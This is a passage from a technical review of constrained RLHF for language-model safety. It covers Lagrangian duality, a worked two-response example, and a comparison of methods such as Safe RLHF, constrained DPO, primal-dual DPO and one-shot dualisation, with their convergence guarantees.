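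For a single constraint, the argument also gives a quick test based on the slope at $\lambda=0$, and Latham and Moharrami build this test into their algorithm. If the slope is zero or positive, ordinary RLHF already meets the threshold and the correct multiplier is zero. If the slope is negative, the correct multiplier is positive and the best policy meets the threshold exactly.

What remains is to show that $D$ has a minimum at all, and Slater's condition guarantees it. Suppose a policy $\bar\pi$ exceeds every threshold by at least $\xi>0$. The dual function is at least as high as the Lagrangian of this one policy, so

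$$D(\lambda)\ge J(\bar\pi)+\xi\sum_j\lambda_j.$$

As the multipliers grow, this lower limit rises without end, so the minimum must lie at finite multipliers. Setting $\lambda=\lambda^*$, where $D$ equals the value of the optimal policy $\pi^*$, gives

$$\sum_j\lambda_j^*\le\frac{J(\pi^*)-J(\bar\pi)}{\xi}.$$

The multipliers can be large only if moving to $\bar\pi$ lowers the objective a lot relative to the margin by which $\bar\pi$ exceeds the constraint thresholds. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) states the condition with a separate margin for each constraint, which helps when some thresholds are much harder to exceed than others.

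The bound is useful because an algorithm can then confine its search to a limited range of multipliers. Since nobody knows $J(\pi^*)$ in advance, Latham and Moharrami replace it with $D(0)$, the value of the problem without constraints. Li and colleagues use a worst-case figure, $\frac{2}{\xi}\big(R_{\max}+\beta\log\frac{1}{p_{\min}}\big)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest size of any reward and $p_{\min}$ is the smallest probability that the reference policy gives to any response. (The lemma from which they start prints the KL term of $\pi^*$ twice, where the second should belong to $\bar\pi$. The worst-case figure is still correct.)

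For a language model, $p_{\min}$ is the probability of a whole response and can be tiny. If the least likely response has 500 tokens, each with a probability of one in a million, then $\log(1/p_{\min})$ is about 6,900, and with $\beta=0.05$ the second term in the brackets is about 345. The sharper bound contains only the divergence of $\bar\pi$ from the reference policy, which may be far smaller. If the reference policy exceeds every threshold, it can serve as $\bar\pi$, and the divergence is then zero.

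With one constraint and a finite list of candidate responses, Latham and Moharrami can test whether a strictly feasible policy exists. They choose the response with the highest estimated constraint score for each prompt, average these scores, and subtract the threshold and a margin for estimation error. A positive result confirms Slater's condition with high probability, while a negative one may only mean that there is too little data. The test doesn't extend directly to several constraints, because a single policy has to exceed all the thresholds at once. It also requires a list of candidate responses, and no one can list every response a language model could write.

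The optimal policy is unique, but the multipliers may not be. Huang and colleagues show that they are unique if no weighted combination of the safety scores depends on the prompt alone. The duplicate scores for insults and harassment don't meet this condition, since their difference is always zero. If their thresholds are equal, the dual function reaches its minimum at many points instead of one. In a test with one safety model, 1,000 prompts and 128 responses per prompt, Huang and colleagues found that the estimated dual function curved upwards around its minimum.

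Under strong duality, the optimal multipliers, if unique, also give the exact rate at which the best achievable objective falls as each threshold rises. Raising the threshold $b_j$ by a small amount $\delta$ lowers $D(\lambda)$ by $\lambda_j\delta$ at any fixed $\lambda$, and lowers the best achievable objective by about $\lambda_j^*\delta$. A large optimal multiplier therefore means that a slightly stricter threshold would reduce the objective substantially. However, the multiplier's size depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling both a score and its threshold halves the multiplier.

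The proof of strong duality relies on $\pi_{\lambda^*}$ being available, and a neural network may be unable to express it.

### A worked example with two responses

The two-response toy problem of Li and colleagues is small enough to solve by hand. It has a single prompt, and $\beta=0.05$.

| | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 |
| Constraint reward | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Probability under the reference policy | 0.3 | 0.7 |

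Let $p$ be the probability of the first response. The average reward is then $p$, and the average constraint reward is $-0.7p+0.3(1-p)=0.3-p$, so the constraint requires $p\le 0.3$. Up to that limit, raising $p$ increases the reward and brings the policy closer to the reference policy, so the optimum is $p=0.3$, which is the reference policy. Li and colleagues state this optimum; the multiplier and the other figures for this example follow from the formulas above.

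The combined scores of the two responses are $1-0.7\lambda$ and $0.3\lambda$, which differ by $1-\lambda$. By the formula for $\pi_\lambda$, the odds of the first response are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{0.3}{0.7}\,e^{(1-\lambda)/0.05}.$$

These odds match the required 0.3 to 0.7 only if the exponent is zero, so the optimal multiplier is $\lambda^*=1$. At that price the two responses have equal combined scores, and the policy has no reason to leave the reference. The dual function is

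$$D(\lambda)=0.05\log\big(0.3\,e^{(1-0.7\lambda)/0.05}+0.7\,e^{0.3\lambda/0.05}\big).$$

| Multiplier | Probability of first response | Average constraint reward | Dual function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nearly 1 | −0.70 | 0.940 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | −0.46 | 0.324 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.300 |
| 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.315 |
| 2 | nearly 0 | 0.30 | 0.582 |

The dual function reaches its minimum of 0.3 at $\lambda=1$. The optimal policy has the same objective value, with an average reward of 0.3 and no KL penalty, so there is no duality gap. Making the threshold stricter by 0.01 forces $p$ down to 0.29 and lowers the objective by almost exactly 0.01, which is consistent with reading $\lambda$ as the rate at which the objective falls as the threshold tightens.

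Small errors in the multiplier have large effects on the policy. If the multiplier is 10% too low, the policy gives the first response 76% of the time, more than twice what the constraint allows. If it is 10% too high, that share drops to about 5%, and the policy loses most of the reward it could have had. The dual function hardly changes, rising from 0.300 to 0.324 in the first case and 0.315 in the second. An algorithm can therefore come close to the minimum value of the dual problem while its policy is still far from optimal.

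The curvature explains this sensitivity. The two constraint rewards differ by 1, so their variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.21 at the optimum, and the curvature is $0.21/0.05=4.2$. Near the optimum, an error of 0.01 in the multiplier therefore changes the probability by about 0.042. With $\beta=0.5$ the curvature would be only 0.42, and multipliers of 0.9 and 1.1 would give probabilities of 0.34 and 0.26. The optimal multiplier generally changes with $\beta$, but here it would still be 1 because the optimum happens to coincide with the reference policy.

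Away from the optimum, the dual function has almost no curvature. At $\lambda=0$ the policy nearly always gives the first response, so the variance is close to zero. The curvature there is about one ten-millionth, and the function is nearly a straight line with a slope of −0.7. Huang and colleagues therefore claim strong convexity, meaning curvature above some fixed positive level, only in a neighbourhood of $\lambda^*$.

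A policy that always gives the second response has a margin of 0.3 and an objective of −0.018, so it can serve as $\bar\pi$. With the true optimum, the bound on the multiplier is 1.06, close to its actual value of 1. Replacing the optimum with $D(0)$, as Latham and Moharrami do, gives a bound of 3.2, and the worst-case figure of Li and colleagues gives 7.1.

At the saddle point, the average constraint reward is zero, so the Lagrangian doesn't depend on the multiplier. The solution is easy to derive analytically, but an algorithm that updates the policy and the multiplier together can fail to converge to it.

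### Without the KL penalty

Setting $\beta=0$ in the same example turns the Lagrangian into a straight line in $p$:

$$\mathcal{L}=p+\lambda(0.3-p)=0.3\lambda+(1-\lambda)p.$$

The best policy always gives the first response when the multiplier $\lambda$ is below 1 and never gives it when $\lambda$ is above 1. At exactly 1, every policy is equally good. The dual function is V-shaped, with a minimum of 0.3 at $\lambda=1$. The best value of the constrained problem is also 0.3, so strong duality still holds.

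However, the correct multiplier no longer identifies the correct policy. Maximising the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*=1$ can give $p=1$, which violates the constraint, or $p=0$, which earns no reward. Selecting $p=0.3$ requires a separate check of the constraint. The KL penalty removes this ambiguity by making the best policy unique for every multiplier. When the penalty is very small, the policy is still unique in theory, but it moves from one extreme to the other over a very narrow range of multipliers.

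### When no policy has room to spare

The example satisfies Slater's condition because a policy can give the first response less often than the limit allows. Two stricter thresholds show what happens when the condition fails.

Raising the threshold by 0.4 changes the constraint rewards to −1.1 and −0.1. Their average is negative under every policy, so the dual function always has a negative slope. It keeps falling as the multiplier grows, so the minimum that the proof of strong duality requires doesn't exist. This is why the weights rise indefinitely when no policy can meet the thresholds.

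Raising the threshold by only 0.3 gives constraint rewards of −1 and 0. Only the policy that never gives the first response now meets the constraint, and its objective is −0.018. The dual function approaches this value as the multiplier grows but never reaches it, because at any finite multiplier the KL penalty keeps the probability of the first response above zero. There is therefore no duality gap, but also no optimal multiplier. At $\lambda=1.5$ the policy already gives the first response only about twice in 100,000 attempts. This violation may be too small to matter in practice, but a theorem about the distance to $\lambda^*$ does not apply, because $\lambda^*$ does not exist.

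Thresholds just short of this limit have finite multipliers, which can be moderate in size. If the constraint allows the first response 1% of the time, the correct multiplier is 1.19. The largest possible margin is then 0.01, and the worst-case bound of Li and colleagues rises to 212. A small margin therefore weakens the guarantee much more than it changes the solution.

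## Algorithms that train a model under constraints

An algorithm for the constrained problem has to find both the right multipliers and the best policy for them. Li and colleagues describe a broad class of published methods with one scheme, which alternates between a policy step and a multiplier step:

$$\pi_{t+1}\approx\arg\max_\pi\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda_t),\qquad \lambda_{j,t+1}=\max\big\{0,\;\lambda_{j,t}-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{t+1}}[h_j(x,y)]\big\}.$$

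The policy step trains the policy to maximise the Lagrangian at the current multipliers. The multiplier step samples responses from the new policy, averages each constraint reward, and uses the averages to raise the multipliers of violated constraints and lower those of constraints with slack. Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the maximum with zero stops a multiplier from becoming negative.

With an exact policy step, the multiplier step is gradient descent on the dual function. In the toy problem with two responses and $\beta=0.05$, the correct multiplier is 1. Suppose the algorithm starts from $\lambda=0$ with a step size of 0.2. The best policy at first gives the forbidden response nearly every time, so the multiplier rises by about 0.14 per step. After eight steps the policy gives that response 31% of the time, close to the permitted 30%, and after ten steps the multiplier is within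 0.0001 of its correct value. These steps take very little computation because the best policy has a formula. For a language model, ten exact policy steps would require ten complete training runs.

The methods differ mainly in how much they train the model for each multiplier update. *Safe RLHF* takes a few gradient steps before each update, while repeated dualisation trains the model almost to completion every time. One-shot dualisation uses the exact formula to find the multipliers, then trains the constrained model once.

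### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF*, by Dai, Pan and colleagues, trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, then optimises the policy with PPO while adjusting the Lagrange multiplier. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that this method already existed in safe reinforcement learning as PPO-Lagrangian.

Annotators first labelled each response as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, then ranked the responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Separating the two rankings made the judgements more consistent. Annotators agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

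The safety labels also settle the zero point of the cost scale, which comparisons alone leave open. Let $C(x,y)$ be the cost of a response, $y_u$ the more harmful response in a pair and $y_s$ the safer one. The cost model minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_u)-C(x,y_s)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_u\,C(x,y_u)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_s\,C(x,y_s)\big)\big],$$

where a label $s$ is 1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual comparison. The other two compare each response with an imaginary one on the border between safe and unsafe, whose cost is zero. A positive cost therefore means that the response is probably unsafe. Over the three rounds of training, the cost models put 85% to 96% of test responses on the correct side of zero, and ranked 74% to 76% of pairs correctly.

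For the policy step, Dai and colleagues subtract half of the KL penalty from the reward and add the other half to the cost. They also divide the combined objective by $1+\lambda$. PPO then maximises the average of

$$\frac{R(x,y)-\lambda\,C(x,y)}{1+\lambda}-\frac{\beta}{2}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Multiplying by $1+\lambda$ gives the usual Lagrangian, but with a KL coefficient of $\beta(1+\lambda)/2$, which equals $\beta$ when $\lambda=1$ and $2\beta$ when $\lambda=3$. A higher multiplier therefore also penalizes divergence from the reference policy more heavily, and the algorithm doesn't solve the constrained problem for a value of $\beta$ fixed in advance.

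The printed loss also applies PPO's clipping to the cost as if it were a reward. If the probability of an unusually costly response has risen above the permitted band, the clipped cost term has zero gradient and no longer pushes the probability back down. Clipping the combined advantage of reward and cost would avoid this.

The multiplier update works on a logarithmic scale:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar C_k-\ell),$$

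where $\bar C_k$ is a running average of the costs and $\ell$ is the limit. This keeps the multiplier positive without a maximum, but makes it sluggish when it is small. With the value $\alpha=0.04$ from the later rounds, an average cost 2 points above the limit raises a multiplier of 1 by about 8% per update, and a multiplier of 0.1 by only 0.8%.

Dai and colleagues ran the procedure for three rounds, starting from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that gave harmful and harmless responses about equally often. Each round used new comparisons, new reward and cost models, and a new run of PPO. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the current model and added the prompts that succeeded. The limit on the average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

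Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% for the final model, Beaver-v3. When people compared the models' responses, Beaver-v3 gained 364 Elo points over Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, it would win about 89% of comparisons with Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and about 80% on harmlessness. These gains come from the full procedure, including the extra data and the attacks, so they don't measure the contribution of the multiplier alone.

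In a separate experiment that bears on the multiplier, Dai and colleagues trained models on the reward minus a fixed multiple of the cost, using seven weights from 0.01 to 100. When GPT-4 compared the models with Alpaca-7B, none of the seven matched *Safe RLHF*'s balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. Duality alone can't explain this, because the constrained solution is also the best policy for some fixed weight. The right weight may have fallen between those tested, which included 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 but none in between. *Safe RLHF* may also have benefited from its changing KL coefficient or from the order in which training emphasised helpfulness and harmlessness. A run with the weight fixed at *Safe RLHF*'s final multiplier would have helped to separate these explanations.

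*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same loop to models that take images as well as text, and keeps the division by $1+\lambda$. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* uses the loop with a simpler policy step, an ordinary policy gradient in which each response is weighted by its reward minus the multiplier times its cost. Huang and colleagues object that a partly trained policy gives the wrong slope for the dual function, which can lead to poor convergence. Li and colleagues keep the small steps but add a prediction of the next gradient.

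### Replacing PPO with DPO

PPO has to generate new responses throughout training and keep the reward and cost models in memory. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) introduces Constrained DPO, which avoids reinforcement learning. It still trains reward and cost models, but uses them to relabel pairs of responses by the combined score at the current multiplier. DPO then trains the policy on the new labels, and the average cost of the policy's responses determines the next multiplier. Liu and colleagues report much higher rewards than an existing safe RLHF method under the same safety constraint.

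Huang and colleagues point out that the multiplier update in this method doesn't take the maximum with zero. The multiplier can therefore become negative when a constraint doesn't bind. In the earlier example with a complete but dangerous answer and a safer one, a harmlessness threshold of 0.2 doesn't bind, so the correct multiplier is zero. Without the maximum, the updates would take the multiplier to −0.55, which would reward harm and cut the share of safe answers from 27% to 7%.

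*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits constrained DPO with explicit safety guarantees, but Du, Kong and Srikant list no theoretical guarantee for its output in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*. They propose primal-dual DPO, which combines DPO with multipliers in a different way. It needs no separate reward model, and they prove a guarantee for it.

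Primal-dual DPO first trains a helpful model $\pi_r$ with ordinary DPO on helpfulness comparisons. The log-ratio $\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ then serves as the reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The second stage uses the harmlessness comparisons. The formula for the best policy at multiplier $\lambda$ can be solved for the cost, just as DPO solves it for the reward, and the result goes into the Bradley-Terry model. The published loss contains $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ several times, but these terms cancel, leaving

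$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi(y_s\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_s\mid x)}-\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi(y_u\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_u\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

This is ordinary DPO on the harmlessness comparisons, with the helpful model as the reference policy and $\beta/\lambda$ as the KL coefficient. A larger multiplier lets the policy move further from the helpful model towards safety. The multiplier update allows $\lambda=0$, but the loss would then divide by zero. The natural fix is to use the helpful model itself in that case.

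Comparisons can't show whether the average cost exceeds a limit, so the theoretical algorithm also collects safety labels. It samples responses from the current policy, and several people label each one "safe" or "unsafe". If the probability of an "unsafe" label is $\sigma(C)$, applying the inverse of $\sigma$ to the observed share of "unsafe" labels gives an estimate of the cost. The estimate is infinite if everyone agrees, because the inverse is infinite at 0 and 1. For a response with a cost of −5, 100 annotators would all answer "safe" about half the time. A usable version has to keep the shares away from 0 and 1.

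At least as published, constrained DPO and primal-dual DPO are closer to repeated dualisation than to *Safe RLHF*. The theoretical version of primal-dual DPO minimises its loss completely in every round, and Huang and colleagues describe constrained DPO in the same way. Li and colleagues, however, group both with *Safe RLHF*, as methods that take a limited number of gradient steps per multiplier update.

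### The guarantee for primal-dual DPO

After $K$ rounds, the theoretical algorithm returns a policy drawn at random from the $K$ that it has trained. With high probability, its shortfall in the objective and its violation of the constraint satisfy

$$\text{shortfall}=O\!\left(\frac{\lambda_1C_{\max}}{\sqrt K}+B\right),\qquad \text{violation}=O\!\left(\frac{\rho}{\lambda_1}\cdot\frac{C_{\max}}{\sqrt K}+\frac{B}{\rho}\right).$$

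Here $C_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a cost, $\lambda_1$ is the starting multiplier, and $\rho$ is an upper bound on the optimal multiplier, obtained from Slater's condition. The algorithm keeps every multiplier between 0 and $2\rho$, where the second bound matches the longer published one up to a constant factor. The term $B$ collects the errors from limited data. It shrinks with more sampled responses, more safety labels per response, and comparisons that better cover the possible responses.

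Halving the terms that shrink as $1/\sqrt K$ takes four times as many rounds, and each round requires a full run of DPO. The result also applies to a policy drawn at random from the $K$ policies, not to the last one. A single policy may violate the constraint badly even when the average violation is acceptable.

The data term is a bigger obstacle for language models. It contains the number of possible prompts multiplied by the number of possible responses, because the proof treats every pair of prompt and response as a separate unknown. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible responses of ten tokens. The theorem shows that the method works in principle with enough data, but the bound is too large to be useful for a real model. Du and colleagues also analyse a version that collects new comparisons during training and favours responses that the data cover poorly.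 This version doesn't need good coverage at the start, but its bound still contains the number of prompts times the number of responses.

### Experiments with primal-dual DPO

The algorithms in the experiments differ from the one in the theorem. In the main version, the multiplier stays fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4. An adaptive version starts from the model trained with a multiplier of 2, then runs 20 more steps and updates the multiplier with costs from an existing cost model.

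Du and colleagues trained the same Alpaca-7B model on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training comparisons, and scored the results with the reward and cost models from the first round of *Safe RLHF*. With multipliers of 2 to 4, their method did better than most of the alternatives on the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, about as well as one of them, and worse than Beaver-v3. The main version ran on one GPU, while Beaver-v3 needed eight. Both versions of their method scored higher than all the others on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

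The results for the adaptive version are puzzling. The table gives average scores on the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, and higher is better in both columns.

| Version | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, cost limit 1.4 | 2.5 | −12.3 |
| Adaptive, cost limit 1.495 | −3.0 | −10.0 |
| Adaptive, cost limit 1.5 | −4.5 | −4.3 |
| Adaptive, cost limit 1.6 | −5.6 | 1.7 |
| Fixed multiplier of 3 | 10.6 | 0.1 |

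Du and colleagues chose the limit of 1.495 and report that the adaptive version significantly improves on the model it starts from. In these figures, the adaptive version is far worse on both qualities than the model with a fixed multiplier of 3. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the scores come from different settings. The harmlessness score is the cost with its sign reversed, so the average cost at the chosen limit was 3.0, about twice the limit. However, the evaluation used a different cost model than training did, and the two scales may not match.

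The scores are also very sensitive to the limit. Moving it from 1.4 to 1.6 changed harmlessness by 8 points and helpfulness by 14. With a fixed multiplier of 3, the amount of helpfulness data matters surprisingly little. Using 1% of the helpfulness comparisons, roughly 270, lowered helpfulness from 0.1 to −0.7 and raised harmlessness from 10.6 to 12.1.

### One-shot dualisation

Huang and colleagues estimate the slope of the dual function from stored responses of the reference policy, so they do not need to train a policy for each multiplier. They call this approach constrained alignment via dualization.

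Their constraints require the trained model's average safety score to exceed the reference policy's by at least $b_j$. Adding the same number to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes both averages equally, so the arbitrary zero point of the scores doesn't affect the constraints. When $b_j = 0$, the trained model must be at least as safe as the reference on average.

The version for developers who already have reward and safety models, MoCAN, works as follows:

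1. Sample many responses to each prompt from the reference policy and score them for helpfulness and safety.
2. For the current multipliers, give each response a weight proportional to $e^{S_\lambda/\beta}$, with the weights for each prompt adding up to one.
3. Compute the weighted average of each constraint reward, which estimates the slope of the dual function, and move the multipliers in the opposite direction, stopping at zero.
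4. Repeat the second and third steps until the multipliers settle, then train the language model once on the combined score.

For the final training, Huang and colleagues use DPO on artificial preferences. They compute the combined score of each response in a pair and draw the winner at random, using the Bradley-Terry probability for those scores. The same scored responses can be reused for other margins or values of $\beta$, so finding new multipliers requires no new samples, although training a model for each new setting still does.

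The multipliers also provably converge. Under Slater's condition and the condition that makes the multipliers unique, gradient descent first reaches a neighbourhood of the solution where the dual function has positive curvature, and then converges linearly. This result holds for the last multipliers without averaging, but it assumes exact gradients.

The preference-based version, PeCAN, needs no separate reward or safety models. It first trains one model with DPO for each quality $k$ and uses the log-ratio $\beta\log(\pi_k/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the score for that quality. The margin requires the average safety score of the reference policy, which is $-\beta$ times the KL divergence of the reference policy from the safety model, up to terms that cancel. The search for multipliers and the final training are the same as in MoCAN, but with these scores. With one constraint, PeCAN trains three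 language models: a helpful one, a safe one and the final one.

### How well the multipliers carry over

The multipliers are correct for the exact best policy, but the trained network may not reach it. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of this gap on Alpaca-7B, using one safety constraint and eight margins from −1.4 to 5.4. For each margin, they computed the multiplier from 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, trained a model with it, and compared the model's safety on test prompts with the prediction. The trained models came close to the predicted safety and nearly met the constraints. The same cost model guided training and measured safety, so this tests the optimisation, not the cost model's accuracy.

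In comparisons by GPT-4, MoCAN had the best safety at any given level of helpfulness among the methods tested. PeCAN did slightly worse, which Huang and colleagues attribute mainly to log-ratios that reflect the preferences imperfectly. These comparisons used the first-round *Safe RLHF* model, whereas Du and colleagues' method lost to the third-round model, so the two results don't rank the methods against *Safe RLHF* on equal terms.

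The search needs many responses per prompt. The multipliers stabilised with about 600 prompts, but they were too high when each prompt had fewer than about 100 responses, especially for large margins. Meeting a large margin requires responses that are rare under the reference policy. A response with probability 0.001 is absent from 88% of samples of 128 responses. If the safest responses are missing, the search needs a higher multiplier to reach the same estimated safety.

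A further theorem allows for errors in the reward and safety models. The loss in the objective is at most a constant multiple of the reward model's error, and the violation of each constraint is at most a constant multiple of its safety model's error. The theorem requires the true solution to satisfy the constraints according to the estimated safety models, a condition that Du and colleagues call hard to verify. The errors are measured on responses from the reference policy, and a trained policy can make some of those responses much more common, so the constants can be large.

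### Repeated dualisation

One-shot dualisation cannot correct a multiplier after training. In the example with a harmlessness threshold of 2.1 and $\beta=1$, the correct multiplier is 0.62 and the best policy gives 70% safe answers. If the network changes the log-odds of the safe answer by only 80% of what the formula requires, it gives about 66% safe answers, and its average harmlessness is 1.99, which violates the constraint.

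An iterative method would measure this shortfall on the trained model, raise the multiplier and train again, so every correction would require another training run. A multiplier of 0.69 would bring the same network up to the threshold.

*Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), uses two nested loops. For each multiplier, the inner loop trains the model to approximately maximise the Lagrangian, and the outer loop then updates the multiplier. Du and colleagues describe the method as extending the one-shot algorithms to several rounds. Like *Safe RLHF*, the method requires a reward model, a cost model and the language model. The paper's main theorem concerns the duality gap that arises because a network can't express every policy.

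Li and colleagues object that training nearly to the optimum for every multiplier takes too much computation. They add that the inner loop can't guarantee an exact solution, because the inner problem is no longer concave once the policy is a network. But the outer loop measures the policy the network has learned. Whether this justifies the extra computation depends on how far a one-shot model misses its threshold. Predicted and measured safety match closely in MoCAN's experiments, which suggests that the correction may be small for a single constraint on a 7-billion-parameter model, but this is weak evidence about several conflicting constraints.

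### Methods without a moving multiplier

A developer who already knows the right multiplier needs no multiplier step. Stepwise alignment, from *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, starts from this case and splits the training into stages. With a helpfulness reward $r$ and a safety score $g$, the best policy factorises as

$$\pi^*\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(r+\lambda^*g)/\beta}\;\propto\;\pi_r\,e^{g/(\beta/\lambda^*)}.$$

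The developer can therefore train for helpfulness first and then for safety, with the helpful model as the new reference policy and a KL coefficient of $\beta/\lambda^*$. In the example with a threshold of 2.1, 27% of answers are safe after the first stage and 70% after the second, which uses a coefficient of 1.62. The developer can handle more constraints by adding more stages.

The second stage has exactly the same loss as primal-dual DPO once the reference policy cancels. Du and colleagues compared primal-dual DPO, their own method, with a stepwise-alignment model already released by its developers and trained with a coefficient of 0.025. Primal-dual DPO uses $\beta=0.1$, so its coefficient at a multiplier of 4 is also 0.025. They report that it outperforms stepwise alignment, but at these settings the gap apparently comes from differences in training details such as the learning rate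 and batch size. Primal-dual DPO's theoretical contribution is its rule for updating the multiplier, but its main experiments don't use that rule.

The weakness of stepwise alignment is that it requires $\lambda^*$. Its guarantee includes a term for the distance between the chosen multiplier and $\lambda^*$, and the algorithm does not reduce that distance. Running the one-shot search first would provide an estimate of $\lambda^*$.

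SafeDPO, from a 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues, needs only one training run. It takes helpfulness comparisons, swaps the two responses wherever the preferred one is unsafe and the other is safe, and then applies DPO. The method assumes that the reference policy can produce at least one safe response to every prompt. Du and colleagues found that it performed much worse than their own method, but they left out the original procedure's additional round of supervised fine-tuning.

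A fixed penalty is another option, and the one that *Certifiable Safe RLHF* proposes. A general result from optimisation explains why a fixed weight can work without matching $\lambda^*$, provided that the penalty applies only to violations. For one constraint with average constraint reward $h(\pi)$, the saddle point gives, for every policy $\pi$ and every weight $c\ge\lambda^*$,

$$J(\pi^*)\;\ge\;J(\pi)+\lambda^*h(\pi)\;\ge\;J(\pi)-c\,\max\{0,-h(\pi)\}.$$

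Therefore, no policy can score higher than the constrained solution on the penalised objective. In the toy problem with $\lambda^*=1$, a penalty of 2 per point of violation gives the correct share of 30% for the forbidden response. An ordinary multiplier of 2 would push that share almost to zero, because it also rewards satisfying the constraint by more than required. However, the penalty has a kink exactly where the constraint begins to bind, and a very large weight makes the objective steep on one side of it.

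Log-barrier methods instead add a term such as $\mu\log h(\pi)$ to the objective. This term falls without limit as the policy approaches the edge of the permitted region. Its gradient contains the factor $\mu/h(\pi)$, which acts as a multiplier and rises as the margin $h(\pi)$ shrinks. In the toy problem with $\mu=0.01$, the best policy gives the forbidden response 29% of the time, which leaves a margin of 0.01 and implies a multiplier of about 1.

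Training has to begin with a policy that satisfies every constraint with some margin. The reference policy in the toy problem wouldn't qualify because it is exactly at the limit. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies this approach to several harmlessness constraints without reward models. It estimates gradients by slightly perturbing the policy and collecting human judgements of the results. This is hard when margins are small, because dividing by a small margin magnifies the effect of errors in estimating it.

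Other approaches change the constraint. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical safety test after training.

The table compares the main methods by what they return and what their theory covers. The last-column entries for constrained DPO, repeated dualisation and SafeDPO follow the comparison by Du and colleagues.

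| Method | Work for each multiplier | Output | Guarantee for the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF* | A few PPO steps | Final model | None |
| Constrained DPO | A run of DPO on relabelled pairs | Trained model | None |
| Primal-dual DPO, in theory | A full run of DPO | Random draw from all rounds | Average over rounds, with error shrinking as $1/\sqrt K$ plus data errors |
| Primal-dual DPO, in experiments | Fixed multiplier, or 20 further steps with updates | One trained model | None for the adaptive version |
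| One-shot dualisation | Reweighting of stored responses | Model trained once, with the final multipliers | Exact policies only, up to errors in the reward and safety models |
| Repeated dualisation | Nearly complete training | Trained model | Bound that depends on what the network can express |
| Stepwise alignment | None, since the multiplier is chosen in advance | Model after the last stage | Bound that grows with the error in the multiplier |
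| SafeDPO | None | Model trained once | None |

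## Last-iterate convergence and why plain updates can miss it

The guarantee for primal-dual DPO applies to a model picked at random from all its rounds, not to the final model. This matters because an algorithm can circle a solution forever, in which case its final position may be anywhere on the circle even though its average position is nearly right.

### What it means to converge

Suppose training produces policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$ and multipliers $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_T$. The duality gap measures how far a pair is from being a saddle point:

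$$\text{gap}_t=\max_\pi\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda_t)-\min_\lambda\mathcal{L}(\pi_t,\lambda).$$

This gap is the total the two sides could gain if each moved while the other stayed fixed, and it is zero only at a saddle point. Taking the minimum over a bounded range of multipliers keeps the gap finite.

Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games*, use the gap to define the first three notions in the table. The fourth is the classical notion.

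| Notion | Quantity that must approach zero | Policy to deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Last iterate | $\text{gap}_T$ | The final one |
| Random iterate | $\frac1T\sum_t\text{gap}_t$ | One from a random step |
| Best iterate | $\min_t\text{gap}_t$ | The best one, if the developer can identify it |
| Average iterate | Gap of the averaged policy and averaged multipliers | The averaged one |

Last-iterate convergence implies random-iterate convergence, which implies best-iterate convergence. In distribution space, random-iterate convergence also implies convergence of the average, because the gap is convex, so the gap of the average is at most the average of the gaps. The reverse fails for an algorithm that circles the solution, since the average of its iterates approaches the solution while the iterates themselves get no closer.

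These notions can differ even for optimistic multiplicative weights, a well-regarded method for two-player games. Cai and colleagues study it on games in which each player has two actions. In every such game with a solution that uses all the actions, the best gap so far shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/6}$, up to a constant that is the same for all games. No comparable guarantee for the average gap can be better than $1/\log T$, and none exists for the last iterate. The last iterate does converge in each individual game, but the number of steps this takes depends on the game and can be arbitrarily large. In the hard cases, a run contains a long block of consecutive steps with large gaps. So a proof that the last iterate eventually converges is of little use for a training run of fixed length unless it comes with a rate and realistic constants.

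### Mixture policies

To use a mixture policy, the developer stores every iterate and picks one at random. If the developer picks again for each prompt, each response's probability is its average over the iterates, so the mixture equals the averaged policy in distribution space.

A short calculation explains why mixtures tend to satisfy constraints. Because the multiplier step stops at zero, $\lambda_{t+1}\ge\lambda_t-\alpha h_t$, where $h_t$ is the average constraint reward at step $t$. Adding this up over $T$ steps gives

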